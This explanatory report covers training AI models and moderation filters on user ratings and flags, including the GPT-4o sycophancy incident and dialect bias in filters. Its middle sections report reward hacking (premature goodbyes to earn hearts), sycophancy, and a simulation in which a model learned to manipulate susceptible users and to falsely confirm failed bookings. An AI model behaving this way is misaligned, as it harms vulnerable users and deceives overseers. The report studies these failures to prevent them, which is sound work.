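The company stores the rated answers, each with the conversation that led to it. It then trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict whether the user would approve of an answer in a given conversation. The company uses this model to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant writes several answers to each of many prompts, and the reward model scores them. The training program adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then repeats the process with new answers.

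Retraining requires a reward model to score the assistant's new answers, because no user has rated them. The model scores answers for all users based on the tastes of those who rate, and it also learns from prank and hostile votes unless the company removes them.

Some methods don't use a reward model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains the assistant directly on the rated answers, making those with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. It suits user ratings because people usually rate one answer at a time, while many other methods need a choice between two answers to the same question.

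Companies usually combine ratings with other measures of quality. In a simple version,

total reward = primary score + w × P(thumbs-up)

The primary score might come from expert reviewers' preferences. P(thumbs-up) is the predicted chance that a user who rates the answer will approve of it, and w is the weight the company gives to ratings.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer that points out the flaw has a primary score of 1.0 and a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up. An agreeable answer that praises the plan has a primary score of 0.6 and a 0.9 chance of a thumbs-up.

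| Weight on ratings (w) | Honest answer | Agreeable answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Honest |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.05 | Honest |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Neither |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.95 | Agreeable |

The agreeable answer wins once the weight on ratings passes a turning point, which equals the honest answer's lead on the primary score divided by the agreeable answer's lead on ratings. Here that is 0.4 / 0.4 = 1. If the primary scorer only partly detects the problem and gives the agreeable answer 0.8, the turning point falls to 0.5. If it scores the two answers equally, any positive weight favours the agreeable one. Ratings therefore have the most influence where the primary score is worst at detecting faults, and users may miss those faults too.

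The effect of w depends on the scale of the ratings. If only one user in a hundred rates an answer, and the reward model predicts the chance that a user will press the thumbs-up, the two chances become 0.005 and 0.009. The agreeable answer then scores higher only when w exceeds 100.

### Training Meta AI to earn hearts

Meta has tested different weights on real users. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of Meta AI's messages would receive a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of messages with a heart to 10% in the million training examples. They then trained three versions of the assistant with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts, and gave each version at least a million real prompts.

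| Weight on predicted hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% increase is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, so they only approximate what reviewers would have found. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions trained to get hearts.

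The farewells are an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The model with the highest weight learned to say goodbye too soon. When one user typed gibberish, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then did the same after each further message. Both versions trained to earn hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

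The reward model also sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when an assistant refuses a request. Removing unsafe examples from the reward model's training data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counteract the bias.

The reward model was still good at its narrow task. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. A company could use such a model to predict whether users will like an update, but Han and colleagues warn that, used alone, it would mainly reward a positive tone.

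A later Meta project gave user ratings a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model's main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. The team tried predicting hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback and whether the user would continue the chat. They eventually used only the predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chats, and only to help select example answers for the model to imitate. User data had remained noisy despite extensive filtering, and Nie and colleagues consider how to use it effectively in reinforcement learning an open question.

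### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's fullest account of what went wrong.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "may have played a part in tipping the scales" toward sycophancy when combined with the others. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence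 that it did so broadly.

The business-plan example shows how two changes that look harmless separately can together favor the agreeable answer over the honest one. With the thumbs signal weighted at w = 0.7, the honest answer scores 1.35 and the agreeable answer 1.23. Suppose a second change adds 0.2 to the agreeable answer's score, perhaps because that answer fits what the assistant remembers about the user. Without the thumbs signal, the honest answer still scores higher, 1.0 to 0.8. With both changes, the agreeable answer scores higher, 1.43 to 1.35. A team that tested each change alone would find nothing wrong. OpenAI has not published the weights it used, so these numbers only illustrate its explanation.

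OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release. The company also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to score well on them even if its answers have become worse. The A/B results were therefore weak evidence that the training had worked as intended.

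Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, discourages flattery. The company had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

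By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

Some evidence suggests that the new signal was not the whole cause. In a post that Fortune quoted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the model's annoying personality, so the problem may have begun before the April update. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models. It is unclear how much the April update changed OpenAI's use of these ratings.

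Removing the thumbs signal would not necessarily end sycophancy either, because paid reviewers can also like flattery. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) describes an earlier study of five AI assistants. All five were sycophantic, and human preference data tended to favour answers that matched users' views over accurate ones.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and poor personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations.

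In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain how it would measure that. It did not promise to stop training on ratings, and it did not make clear in either account whether the thumbs signal would return in later models. The tests on flagged conversations in OpenAI's 2026 system cards are a safer use of flags, because a grader checks the new answers for errors and pleasing the user does not help a model pass.

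### Learning which users to mislead

Six months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in a simulation that training on user feedback could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. The model talked to users simulated by other AI models, which rated its replies. The researchers used KTO to train it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

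The researchers wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. Users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, asked political questions, or wanted to book something such as a flight. The booking tool always failed, and users couldn't see the error.

When all the simulated users gave exploitable feedback, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use, theft and violence, agreed with extreme political opinions, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Even careful users couldn't have given the false booking confirmations a thumbs-down, because they had no way to detect them.

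Williams and colleagues then made only a small share of the users susceptible. In the conversations about harmful habits, the descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other users were independent and rated bad advice poorly. Even when 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer stated that these users were gullible.

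Average ratings would barely reveal such a change. Suppose 200 of 10,000 users are susceptible. The other 9,800 receive good advice and approve of it 60% of the time. The susceptible users approve of good advice 40% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. If the model starts giving harmful encouragement to the susceptible users alone, the overall approval rate rises from 59.6% to 60.6%. An A/B test would show a slight improvement, and a random sample of 400 conversations would contain only about eight with susceptible users.

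The researchers first mixed standard safety examples into the training, but the model kept most of its harmful behaviour even when these made up 75% of the data. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model's behaviour seemed harmful, using a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm. Another version also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, the model trained with filtering learned to discourage people from booking instead of falsely claiming success, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect than a false confirmation, which the traveller will eventually discover.

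Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original, and they showed no difference for the model that targeted 2% of users. Adding safety examples improved some test scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a company that relied on those scores could have believed it had fixed the problem.

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected problems, and no real people took part. In the conversations about trying something harmful, they gave users who went ahead a good experience, which they admit is unrealistic. The models are small and old by today's standards, although the harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

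Later work with real users has found milder signs of the same incentives. Claude users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with potential for disempowerment. Han and colleagues found that training for hearts had its largest effect in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They compared types of conversation rather than types of people, so their results don't show whether the model treated vulnerable users differently.

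### Do users' complaints improve a model?

Rewarding thumbs-ups uses only whether a rating is positive or negative, while a written complaint can also explain what to fix. Two studies reach different conclusions about whether using this extra information helps. Both used complaints that people typed into the chat, some of which would not count as flags.

Liu and colleagues used two public collections of conversations. LMSYS comes from a site where people compare models, and WildChat from a free chatbot people used for everyday tasks. Complaints showed where users were dissatisfied. Refusals did not explain the complaints, because models refused fewer than 3% of requests whether the user reacted well or badly. Praise was less trustworthy, because requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised a model for giving harmful material it should have refused.

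For the training experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that had drawn complaints. It wrote one set using the complaint and the other afresh from the original question. The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time and tested them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer questions from WildBench. GPT-4 graded the answers.

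Training on the complaints improved MT-Bench scores in three of four comparisons and made no real difference in the fourth, but it lowered WildBench scores in all four. Mistral-7B trained on WildChat, for example, rose from 5.77 to 6.32 on MT-Bench but fell from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench. WildBench scores may have fallen because its questions contain clear instructions, while complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes. Using KTO to promote praised answers and suppress criticised ones gave mixed results. With labels from LMSYS, Vicuna-7B did not improve on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench.

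Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in September 2026 that complaints are useful and that AI judges overlook the benefit. They planted errors in 500 good answers, mostly about code and mathematics, making four faulty versions of each. In one example, they deleted the condition from a database command so it would erase every account instead of only inactive ones. They also took 1,000 real complaints, keeping only those that a model judged relevant to anyone asking the same question. Two models then revised each answer with and without the complaint.

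| Errors | Model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint | Judge preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 43% | 78% | 81% |
| Real | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers cases where only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem. A good judge should nearly always prefer that revision, but Gemini 3.1 Pro often chose the other or declared a tie. Improvements in style seemed to sway it. It did worst on errors that a similarly capable model couldn't fix without help, which suggests that a judge and a model of similar ability miss the same errors.

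Even vague complaints helped with the planted errors. A complaint that explained the solution raised the share of these errors fixed by about 9 points for the larger model and 32 for the smaller one. Pointing out the problem without a solution added about 6 and 17 points, and saying only that something was wrong added 3 and 10. A thumbs-down with no comment is closest to saying only that something was wrong, so a company that collects only thumbs loses much of the benefit.

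The findings conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues tested whether training a model on complaints about answers to some questions improved its answers to others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training and tested whether a complaint about an answer helped a model repair that answer. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but that is a guess, since a model can repair one database command without learning to write better ones.

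Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded personal requests when selecting complaints, while Liu and colleagues included every type of negative feedback that their software detected. Training on a personal request, such as one user's request for a vegan recipe, could teach a model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

The argument about biased judges weakens one of Liu and colleagues' results. When a reward model compared the two kinds of rewrite for LMSYS, it preferred the one based on the complaint only 19% of the time, or 48% if it could read the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar preference in their own judge, even though the complaints had led to more repairs. But bias alone explains the training results less convincingly, because the same GPT-4 judge generally gave models trained with complaints better scores on MT-Bench and worse scores on WildBench.

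For real complaints, an answer counts as fixed if it does what the complaint asked for, which is a poor test when the user is wrong. If a learner insists that a correct translation is mistaken, a model that gives in would count as having fixed it. Human checks agreed well with the automated verdicts on planted errors, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but the kappa for real complaints was only 0.24. The case for using complaints to repair known errors is therefore strong, but the size of the benefit in real conversations is uncertain.

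A fairer test would be to train two copies of a model on rewrites of the same conversations, one set written with the complaints and one without. Experts who didn't know which copy was which would then grade both copies' answers to new questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that people had great difficulty making even single comparisons, because the answers were long and required specialist knowledge, so this test would be expensive.

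### Safeguards for training

A company can get much of the benefit of flags by having experts read the flagged conversations and training the model on their corrections instead of the users' ratings. In the original worked example, users flagged 30 failures and 49 sound answers. Training a model to avoid everything they flagged would discourage more good answers than bad ones. Experts could check all 79 and write better answers for the 30 failures. They should also correct failures found in a random audit, since users mostly flag obvious faults.

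Experts disagree too, but the company may not need several opinions on every training example. Nie and colleagues had three annotators compare how engaging replies were, and found that reward models trained on one randomly chosen opinion per comparison did about as well as those trained only on unanimous comparisons. Agreement mattered more in testing, where one reward model's accuracy rose from 67% to 71% on unanimous comparisons but only from 59% to 60% on comparisons labelled by one person. Testing only on the latter would have hidden most of the improvement. They caution that factual questions may need stricter agreement in training as well.

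If the company does use ratings as a reward, it should try several weights and have reviewers check the answers at each one, without seeing how users rated them. It could also set a minimum standard that no number of thumbs-ups can override. Han and colleagues suggest something similar, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high. In the business-plan example, a minimum primary score of 0.9 rules out the agreeable answer whatever the value of w. If another honest answer is kinder, with a primary score of 0.95 and a 0.7 chance of a thumbs-up, ratings can still give it a higher total reward than the blunt one. The minimum helps only if the primary scorer can detect flattery.

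A reward can become unreliable even when it comes from trained annotators. For version 12 of Meta's character model, a reward model scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's in 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from real users, but in only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. The new version also used far more emojis, and users' engagement did not improve significantly in the live test. The team had optimized the model too heavily for the scores of an imperfect reward model. It now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the win rates on user and internal conversations, as a warning. The team was aiming for engagement, so this threshold may not suit an assistant that should be accurate.

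Delayed ratings can reduce the advantage of flattery. Suppose that a month later, after the flaw in the business plan has cost money, only 40% of users still approve of the agreeable answer, while 80% now approve of the honest one. If the company used those ratings in the reward, the honest answer would earn the higher reward whatever weight the ratings had. But such ratings may be hard for a reward model to predict, since Han and colleagues found that long-term outcomes, such as whether people keep using the product, are harder to predict from individual answers.

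Continued use is a poor substitute for later approval, because people may return to an assistant that provokes them or makes them dependent. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million messages from Meta's BlenderBot chatbot to test signals for choosing replies. Choosing the reply most likely to get any response raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, while choosing the one most likely to get a joyful response of at least five words lowered it to 8.5%. Neither signal measures accuracy, and selecting for joyful responses may reward flattery. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of one reaction, so that engineers can see which behaviour a model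 is exploiting and penalise that exploitation.

Finally, the company needs tests that don't depend on users' approval and that can stop a release. In a 2026 passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic describes using a classifier to check whether Claude maintained its position when challenged and gave only the praise an idea deserved. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A release test should report results for such topics separately, because a low average can hide high rates in some of them.

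Testing before release should also include conversations like those used in training. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, AI judges could recognise open encouragement of harmful habits there, even though the public tests missed it. They were less reliable at spotting subtle steering, so people should read some of these conversations too, especially those with users who seem distressed or dependent. The company should decide before testing which results would block the release, and who can block it on judgment alone. OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but their doubts could not outweigh the model's good ratings.

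## Retraining a moderation filter on user flags

A company can also use flags to retrain its moderation filter, the classifier that decides which messages and answers to block or send for review. Users can flag a flattering answer because they see it, but they can't flag an answer that the filter has hidden from them. If a badly trained filter hides answers by mistake, the company may therefore not learn about these mistakes from flags.

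### How flags become labels

To train a filter, engineers label a set of messages as harmful or acceptable, then adjust the filter until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. The filter gives each new message a score from 0 to 1 and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold blocks more harmful messages but also more acceptable ones.

The simplest way to use flags is to label every flagged message harmful, including those that users flagged as a joke or by mistake. A more careful company has reviewers check flagged messages and trains the filter on their verdicts. *A Hub-and-Spoke Model for Content-Moderation-at-Scale on an Information-Sharing Platform* (2020) describes such a design, in which editors give the final label and the classifier predicts their decision from which users flagged the message.

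According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, staff who checked users' reports sometimes found a different violation from the one the user had chosen, and sometimes found no violation.

Appeals supply labels for the opposite mistake, which is blocking an acceptable message. When a user contests a block and a reviewer agrees with the user, the company gains a correctly labeled example.

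### Why an unflagged message is not a safe one

A filter also needs examples of acceptable messages, which are easiest to find among the messages nobody flagged. But some of those are harmful, and a filter trained on flags learns to predict how often users flag a kind of message, not how often it is harmful. Suppose users never flag acceptable messages, and 90% of messages containing a certain coded insult are harmful, but users recognise and flag only 2% of those. The filter learns a score of 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. If only 10% of messages containing a certain swear word are harmful and users flag all of those, the score is 0.10. The filter will then rate messages containing the swear word as more than five times as likely to be harmful as those containing the coded insult.

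Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, met this problem when it trained a classifier on flags (Punyon and Montrose, 2020, *The Unfriendly Robot*). Its users flag other people's comments, not AI answers, but the labels have the same weakness. Out of 83.6 million comments, users had flagged 0.137% as offensive, and moderators had accepted the flags on 0.105%. The company then asked moderators and interested users to rate comments from random posts. The median rater called 3.5% of them unfriendly, 33 times the share with accepted flags.

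Part of the gap arises because the raters were looking for unfriendliness while ordinary visitors were trying to fix their code. The reporting form may also have contributed, because until mid-2018 its only flag for such comments was "offensive", which a user might not choose for a condescending remark. In August 2018 the company introduced separate flags for rude or abusive comments and for unfriendly or unkind ones (Stack Overflow, *Welcome Wagon*, 2018).

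Punyon and Montrose trained the filter on every comment that users had flagged as offensive, labelled "unfriendly", and an equal number of random comments, labelled "not unfriendly". Both sets contained mislabelled comments. Judging by the site's overall figures, moderators had rejected the flags on almost a quarter of the flagged comments. If the volunteer raters were right, about 3.5% of the random comments were unfriendly.

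The classifier matched 85% of the labels in a test set, and some of the mismatches were due to wrong labels. It picked out unfriendly comments that nobody had flagged, and it passed flagged comments that said things like "Thank you". A classifier can overcome scattered errors like these because similar comments have the right label, but not when users overlook a whole kind of unfriendliness.

The company put the classifier to work in July 2019 and replaced it with a retrained version in September.

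| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 1,715,693 | 4,251,723 |
| Comments the classifier flagged | 15,564 | 35,341 |
| Share of those flags that moderators accepted | 43.9% | 72.7% |
| Comments users flagged | 4,870 | 11,810 |
| Share of those flags that moderators accepted | 60.4% | 63.7% |

With version 2, moderators removed 4.4 times as many comments as they would have on users' flags alone. Punyon and Montrose don't explain what they changed in the retraining, so readers can't credit the improvement to any particular kind of label.

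The acceptance rates measure precision but not recall. Moderators removed 0.78% of comments after flags from users and the second classifier. If 3.5% of comments were unfriendly, more than three quarters of the unfriendly ones remained. Moderators also accepted some of the classifier's flags on comments that deserved removal for reasons other than unfriendliness. Punyon and Montrose doubt that the classifier can recognise new forms of unfriendliness, and they asked users to keep flagging.

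### When the filter chooses its own evidence

Stack Overflow's classifier only proposed flags, and moderators made the decisions. A filter that blocks messages automatically also determines which labels the company can collect later. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records can't show which rejected applicants would have repaid. Likewise, users can flag only the messages a filter lets through, and the company learns about a wrong block only if someone appeals.

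Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers in each of two languages, and 500 in each are harmful. Users flag 20% of the harmful answers in language A but 5% in language B, because the report form isn't available in B. They never flag harmless answers. In each language, 100 of the harmless answers resemble harmful ones, such as explanations of what an insult means, and the filter can't distinguish them from harmful answers.

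The company labels flagged answers harmful and all others safe. It trains a filter on these labels and blocks answers that the filter scores above 10%. In the second round, the assistant gives the same kinds of answers in the same numbers. The company now also labels blocked answers harmful, unless an appeal succeeds.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| **Round 1, no filter** | | |
| Harmful answers that users see | 500 | 500 |
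| Flags | 100 | 25 |
| Filter's score for answers that look harmful | 100/600 = 17% | 25/600 = 4% |
| **Round 2, with the filter** | | |
| Harmful answers blocked | 500 | 0 |
| Harmless answers blocked | 100 | 0 |
| Harmful answers that users see | 0 | 500 |
| Flags | 0 | 25 |
| Successful appeals | 5 | 0 |
| Filter's score after retraining on both rounds | 695/1,200 = 58% | 50/1,200 = 4% |

The answers in the two languages were equally harmful at first. After one round of training, the filter blocks every harmful answer in A, along with 100 harmless ones, but protects no users of B. Further rounds won't help them, because each adds another 25 flags and 475 harmful answers that the company labels safe.

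In A, the filter's score more than triples, although no user or reviewer has confirmed any of its blocks. The filter's own decisions have become its training labels. The company could leave blocked answers out of the training data, but then it would get no new examples of harm in A. Users raise no flags in the second round, which doesn't reveal the problem with A and might suggest that everything is fine.

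Reviewers can break this loop more easily than a bank can, because they can read a blocked answer and judge it, while a bank can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A random audit that included blocked answers would therefore show that both languages have the same rate of harm.

### How dialect affects the labels

In the example, users flag too few messages in one language. Labels can also be wrong because the people who judge messages misread a dialect. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that paid workers had labelled. In one, the workers were much more likely to label tweets in African American English "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42).

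A classifier trained on those labels repeated the pattern. Among tweets that the workers had not labelled offensive, it marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English more typical of white users. The true gap could be wider, because the test used the same workers' labels.

The researchers then asked new workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. For tweets in African American English, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". When the researchers told another group the likely dialect of each tweet, the figure fell to 33.1%. Both groups saw the same tweets, so some of the offence came from not knowing how the writer normally spoke. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

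These workers were paid to label tweets, whereas users flag messages they come across. Users may still make the same mistake, and a company that trains on their flags would then build it into the filter. None of the dialect research described here measures how often that happens.

Replacing human reviewers with AI models may not help. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 20 pairs of messages with the same content in standard American English and African American English. Eighteen of the models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average gap across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. With only 20 pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction was consistent. A company that uses such a model to check flags on messages from speakers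 of this dialect may confirm the users' mistakes.

Commercial moderation filters flag acceptable posts and miss hateful ones. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them with more than five million queries. OpenAI's filter flagged 41.1% of the acceptable posts in a collection where the hate speech was mostly explicit, and missed 53.4% of the hateful posts in a collection where it was mostly implied. Words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed to false alarms. Some of the filters dated from 2023, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

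More recent tests also show that dialect can make one filter flag more harmless prompts and another miss more harmful ones. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had an AI model rewrite prompts for image generators in five English dialects. A small open-source filter flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English but 43.8% of those in Chicano English, a dialect associated with Mexican American communities. OpenAI's Moderation API, a filter for outside developers, rarely flagged harmless prompts in any dialect. But it caught fewer of the harmful prompts when they were in dialect, 25.4% in Jamaican English compared with 30.0% in standard English.

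To check whether unusual spelling alone caused these differences, the researchers added typing errors to the standard prompts. The errors barely changed how often the small filter flagged harmless prompts. But they accounted for more than half of the drop in detection by OpenAI's filter for Jamaican English, so much of that drop may not be specific to the dialect. No native speakers checked the rewritten prompts.

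Kim and colleagues also retrained the small filter. When they used only standard English, its accuracy was 95% on average but 68% for the worst-served group. Training it on equal shares of all six varieties removed the gap. Even when only 1% of the examples, about 40 prompts, were in dialect, the gap in false alarms was almost zero.

That result is encouraging, but the test was probably easy, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and the filter could learn to recognise the collection instead of the harm. Each rewritten prompt also kept the label of its standard English original, whereas a company that collects dialect messages through flags would get labels that include users' misjudgments, which balancing the data can't correct.

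### Remedies and their costs

The main remedy is for reviewers to check random samples of both blocked and allowed material. The company should add their verdicts to the training data as well as using them to measure errors, because the samples include harmful material that nobody flagged and harmless material that nobody appealed. Reviewers spend most of their time reading ordinary answers. If 5% are harmful, they have to read about 4,000 to find 200 harmful ones.

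This work also affects the reviewers and the people whose messages they read. Hartmann and colleagues describe outsourced moderators who suffer severe mental health problems and earn as little as $1.80 an hour. Users may not expect a stranger to read a private conversation that neither they nor the filter flagged. The company can limit the intrusion by removing names and showing reviewers only as much of the conversation as they need, but reviewers who see too little context may mistake a joke between friends for a threat.

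Having several people review each case reduces the effect of one person's carelessness, at several times the cost. It does less to correct mistakes that the reviewers share. For example, if 20% of reviewers know a dialect and the company picks three at random, those who know it will form a majority only about 10% of the time. The company would do better to send cases involving the dialect to people who know it, and to record disagreements instead of discarding the minority view.

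It is cheaper to tell reviewers a message's likely dialect, as Sap and colleagues did. But software has to predict the dialect, and a wrong prediction could lead reviewers to excuse a real insult. The choice of reviewers also affects what counts as harmful. At Stack Overflow, the median employee rated 6.5% of comments unfriendly, nearly twice the median outside rater's share.

The company should report false alarms and missed harm separately for each language and dialect. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, show why it needs both figures. They tested five open filters in 11 languages on hateful messages that contained no slurs or swearing, and on harmless messages that resembled hate speech. These are the results for one of the larger filters, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B.

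| Language | Harmless messages flagged | Hateful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The filter was less likely to flag messages in Hindi, whether or not they were hateful. Hindi therefore had the lowest false-alarm rate of all 11 languages, and a company that measured only false alarms would mistakenly think it served Hindi speakers best.

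More capable filters did not solve this problem. In nine of the languages, the two larger AI filters were much better than a small one at telling hateful messages from harmless ones, but in Arabic and Hindi, all three did little better than chance. Their developers had designed them to check requests to AI models, not to detect hate speech. Two of the researchers work for a company that builds safety filters, though they did not test its product.

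Comparing a filter's error rates across languages takes many cases. According to Sabadin and colleagues, if a filter's usual error rate is 10%, an evaluation needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language where the rate is 20%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800. With only 100 cases in each of ten languages, the best and worst would typically differ by about nine points even if the filter were equally accurate in all of them. The company needs this many cases for each kind of error, and to compare dialects it must find out or guess how each user speaks, which raises privacy concerns.

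Appeals can correct mistakes that sampling misses, but only if users know the filter blocked something and can reach a person with the authority to reverse the decision. The company should keep the original message and the filter's score so the reviewer can see what went wrong. It should also check a sample of blocks that nobody appealed, since people who write confidently in the company's main language may be more likely to appeal.

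Appeals reveal little about the bans that nobody appealed. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It therefore reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed, but only 0.4% of all bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans in total would be wrongful. Unappealed bans may well be wrong less often, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

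In the second half of 2024, Anthropic overturned about 4% of appealed bans, based on the totals in its *Platform Security* (2025). The increase since then could mean that the company makes more mistakes, reviews appeals more generously or receives stronger appeals. These figures don't measure a filter's errors, because Anthropic also bans accounts for other reasons, such as signing up from an unsupported country.

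### What AI companies publish about their filters

Anthropic acknowledges in *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* that its filters for weapons-related content sometimes block normal messages, and it asks users for patience. In *Blocking and Removing Content from Claude*, it asks users to report problems with its safety mechanisms by email, with enough detail for staff to reproduce them. Outsiders cannot learn from these statements how often the filters are wrong.

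The companies' reports for European regulators describe procedures in more detail than results. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, which covers most of 2024, states that human raters periodically check the filters' output and that a person reviews appeals against account closures. It also reports that a new version of the moderation model improved by 42% on an internal test combining precision and recall, but a relative improvement doesn't show how many acceptable messages the filter still blocks. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its filters as versions of Claude with special instructions or extra training. The dialect bias that Törnberg found in language models could therefore affect them, but the report gives no error rates by dialect.

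None of these documents states whether user flags become training labels for the filters, or how the company labels messages that nobody flagged. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the loop described above affects a filter.

European rules may soon bring more evidence. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI must meet the stricter duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The standard reporting tables for such services include the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation for each language. Those figures could show whether a filter fails Arabic speakers, but a single figure for English would not show whether it performs worse on some dialects.
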